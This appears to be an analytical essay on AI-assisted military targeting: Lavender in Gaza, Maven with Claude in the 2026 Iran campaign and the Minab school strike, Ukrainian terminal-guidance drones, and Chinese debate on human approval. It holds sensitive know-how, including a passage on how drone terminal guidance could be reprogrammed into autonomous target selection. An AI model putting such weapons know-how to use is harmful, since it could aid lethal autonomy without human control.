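In Gaza, the Israeli army used software to recommend targets on a larger scale than in any earlier war. One system, the Gospel, recommended buildings, and another, Lavender, rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Both are decision-support systems, and an officer has to approve each target.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation that Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had at one point marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time,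 and then allowed its wide use.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The few officers who gave the account were anonymous and could speak only for their own units, but the army did not publish the records that would settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since an officer under pressure could complete the required independent examination in 20 seconds.

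If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five minutes each, the review would take about 3,100 hours, or just over two weeks for 20 officers working ten hours a day, which is a modest commitment for an army at war.

The officers said the pressure for such short reviews came from superiors who wanted more targets. The enemy's speed did not require them, since by the officers' account the army often struck these men at home, at night, with their families. A man asleep in a known building leaves more time for review than a launcher that will move in ten minutes. The usual military argument for dropping approval, that the target will escape, therefore does little to explain why approval became so cursory here.

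### Iran: what does one strike every 48 seconds mean?

The United States and Israel opened their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 with nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at more than 1,000 targets after 24 hours and 13,000 after a month.

Nine hundred strikes in 12 hours is an average of one every 48 seconds. This rate does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because staffs had prepared many of the targets before the war and many people worked on them at once. If 50 officers had spent five eight-hour days on the 900 targets, each target would have received more than two hours of one officer's time, compared with 48 seconds if a single officer had approved them all during those 12 hours.

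The pace later fell to roughly 400 targets a day, or one every three and a half minutes. The slower pace does not necessarily mean that reviews became more careful, because staffs may have had less time for each new target as they used up the lists they had prepared in peacetime.

American forces planned with the Maven Smart System. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data in one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to hit each target and drafted courses of action, including the munitions. This is close to the "order dispatch" that the PLA officers Gao and Chen proposed in 2025, so the American system is some evidence that the idea can work in war.

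The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number of targets struck, but they may not have been the same ones. Admiral Cooper promised that people would always make the final decision to shoot, but a review of either two hours or ten seconds would satisfy that promise.

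### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, 123 of them children, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

Some of the facts are not seriously disputed. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from videos, human rights reports and interviews, and reports that at least one American missile struck the school. Satellite images show that the building once belonged to a neighbouring naval base but had been separate for about a decade. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt.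 A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall to 2015.

The explanation for the error comes from what officials have told reporters about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. People briefed on its preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as military when it reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. CCTV, relaying American reports in September, said that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

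The Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike has been slow and opaque. Members of Congress demanded its findings in July 2026 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Days later, three sources told CNN that leaders had held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence tied to the strike (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026).

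Critics go further and infer that reliance on AI caused the strike, or that its speed left no time to check. The officials' remarks about Maven partly support the first claim, and Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. But sources told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people were at fault, and a system that receives a school labelled as a naval building will recommend it even if its software works correctly. There is no public evidence for the second claim, because no one has disclosed how long any officer spent on this target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision, but he offered this only as an opinion.

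Outdated target data is therefore the best-supported explanation, and too much trust in Maven probably contributed. The staff who waited for a warning that never came were working under a rule of human approval, but they showed the form of automation bias to which supervisors are especially prone.

The school was a fixed target, so the strike could have waited a day, and replacing approval with supervision would have gained nothing. Requiring approval did not prevent the error either. A longer review would have helped only if the officer had used it to ask for a recent photograph. Semafor notes that reviewers who did not compare current images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label. Software can make that comparison for thousands of sites overnight. In this case, more automation in checking targets could have protected the children better than another officer looking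 at the same label.

Speed may still have contributed indirectly. A staff preparing 1,000 targets for the first day has less time to update the file on each one than a staff preparing 100. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the first strikes.

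### Ukraine: when the drone finishes the attack alone

Pilots in Ukraine typically steer attack drones by video from an onboard camera. The video link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and nears the enemy's jammers, so many pilots lost the picture just before impact.

Terminal autonomy addresses these last seconds. The pilot finds a vehicle, decides to attack it and marks it on the screen. Software follows the marked shape from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. If the software starts steering 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, the software controls the drone for the last 20 seconds.

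Here a person approves the attack, but it may then be impossible to cancel. If a child walks up to the vehicle in those 20 seconds, the pilot cannot call off a drone that has lost its link. The software can also switch from the marked truck to a similar one beside it. The risk is still much smaller than with a drone that spends half an hour choosing its own target, because a person saw this vehicle moments before the strike.

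Autonomous guidance offers a large military gain. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in March 2025 that it raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a force needs on average fewer than two drones for each hit, down from nearly seven. The estimates rely on people who make and use the drones, and results vary with the weather, the jamming and the target. Whatever the true size of the gain, a force can have it without giving up human approval, because the software takes over only after the pilot has chosen the target.

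Some weapons can do more without an operator. When Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at their bases in June 2025, its security service said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes. People had chosen the bases and the type of aircraft in advance, so they had approved an area and a class of target. The same month, Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound dangerous, and a wrecked drone's electronics are better evidence of what it could do than of what its operators let it do.

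In 2026, Aero Center and the other Ukrainian firms that Air Force Times interviewed still left the final strike to a person. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a danger familiar from semi-autonomous warfare. Matviyuk, a developer at Aero Center, told the newspaper that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them.

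According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited in the same article, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. Software has improved greatly since then, but Matviyuk's complaint about camouflage may remain valid, because soldiers adapt their nets and decoys to what the software has learned.

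The manufacturers' restraint is partly practical, so it could end if the software improved enough or pilots became scarce. A company can also turn terminal guidance into target selection on the same drone by changing the software to target the first object it classifies as a tank instead of one the pilot has marked.

### What Chinese writers take from these wars

Chinese military writers have used recent wars mainly to argue for speed. A 2021 PLA Daily list of shrinking OODA cycles, for example, ended with the drone strikes in Nagorno-Karabakh. He, Xu and Liu's essay on striking enemy headquarters appeared in July 2026, five months after the opening attack on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They may have had that attack in mind when they called for "parallel flow" in place of a series of human decisions. But the Iranian case only weakly supports their proposal, because American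 and Israeli planners had time to prepare and Cooper said that people kept the final decision.

The same month, Tu, Song and Yang drew a more cautious lesson from foreign drones and insisted that people must keep the final decision. Marking a target before the link fails, as Ukrainian forces do, is one way to keep that decision with a person under jamming, though Tu, Song and Yang do not require it.

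The Chinese public learned of Minab as a story about American failure. CCTV's report covered the old images, the analyst's unread note, the excessive trust in Maven and Washington's refusal to accept responsibility, but drew no lesson for China's own forces. The PLA Daily essay of 5 November 2026 came closer to drawing one when it argued that AI hides uncertainty inside the command chain. A confident label on a ten-year-old photograph is a good example of this. A week later, the same newspaper published Sheng, Liang and Song's forecast of a move away from human approval, so Chinese officers have evidently not settled the matter, even after these wars.

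For a war over Taiwan, the Patriot friendly-fire losses are probably a better guide than the strikes on Iran. Chinese batteries would have to pick out American and Taiwanese missiles among thousands of Chinese flights, with airliners nearby in the first hours and heavy jamming of the signals that identify friendly aircraft. Letting a battery fire unless someone objects would stop more missiles in a large salvo, but on a quieter day, when there are thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, Chinese pilots could be the most likely victims.
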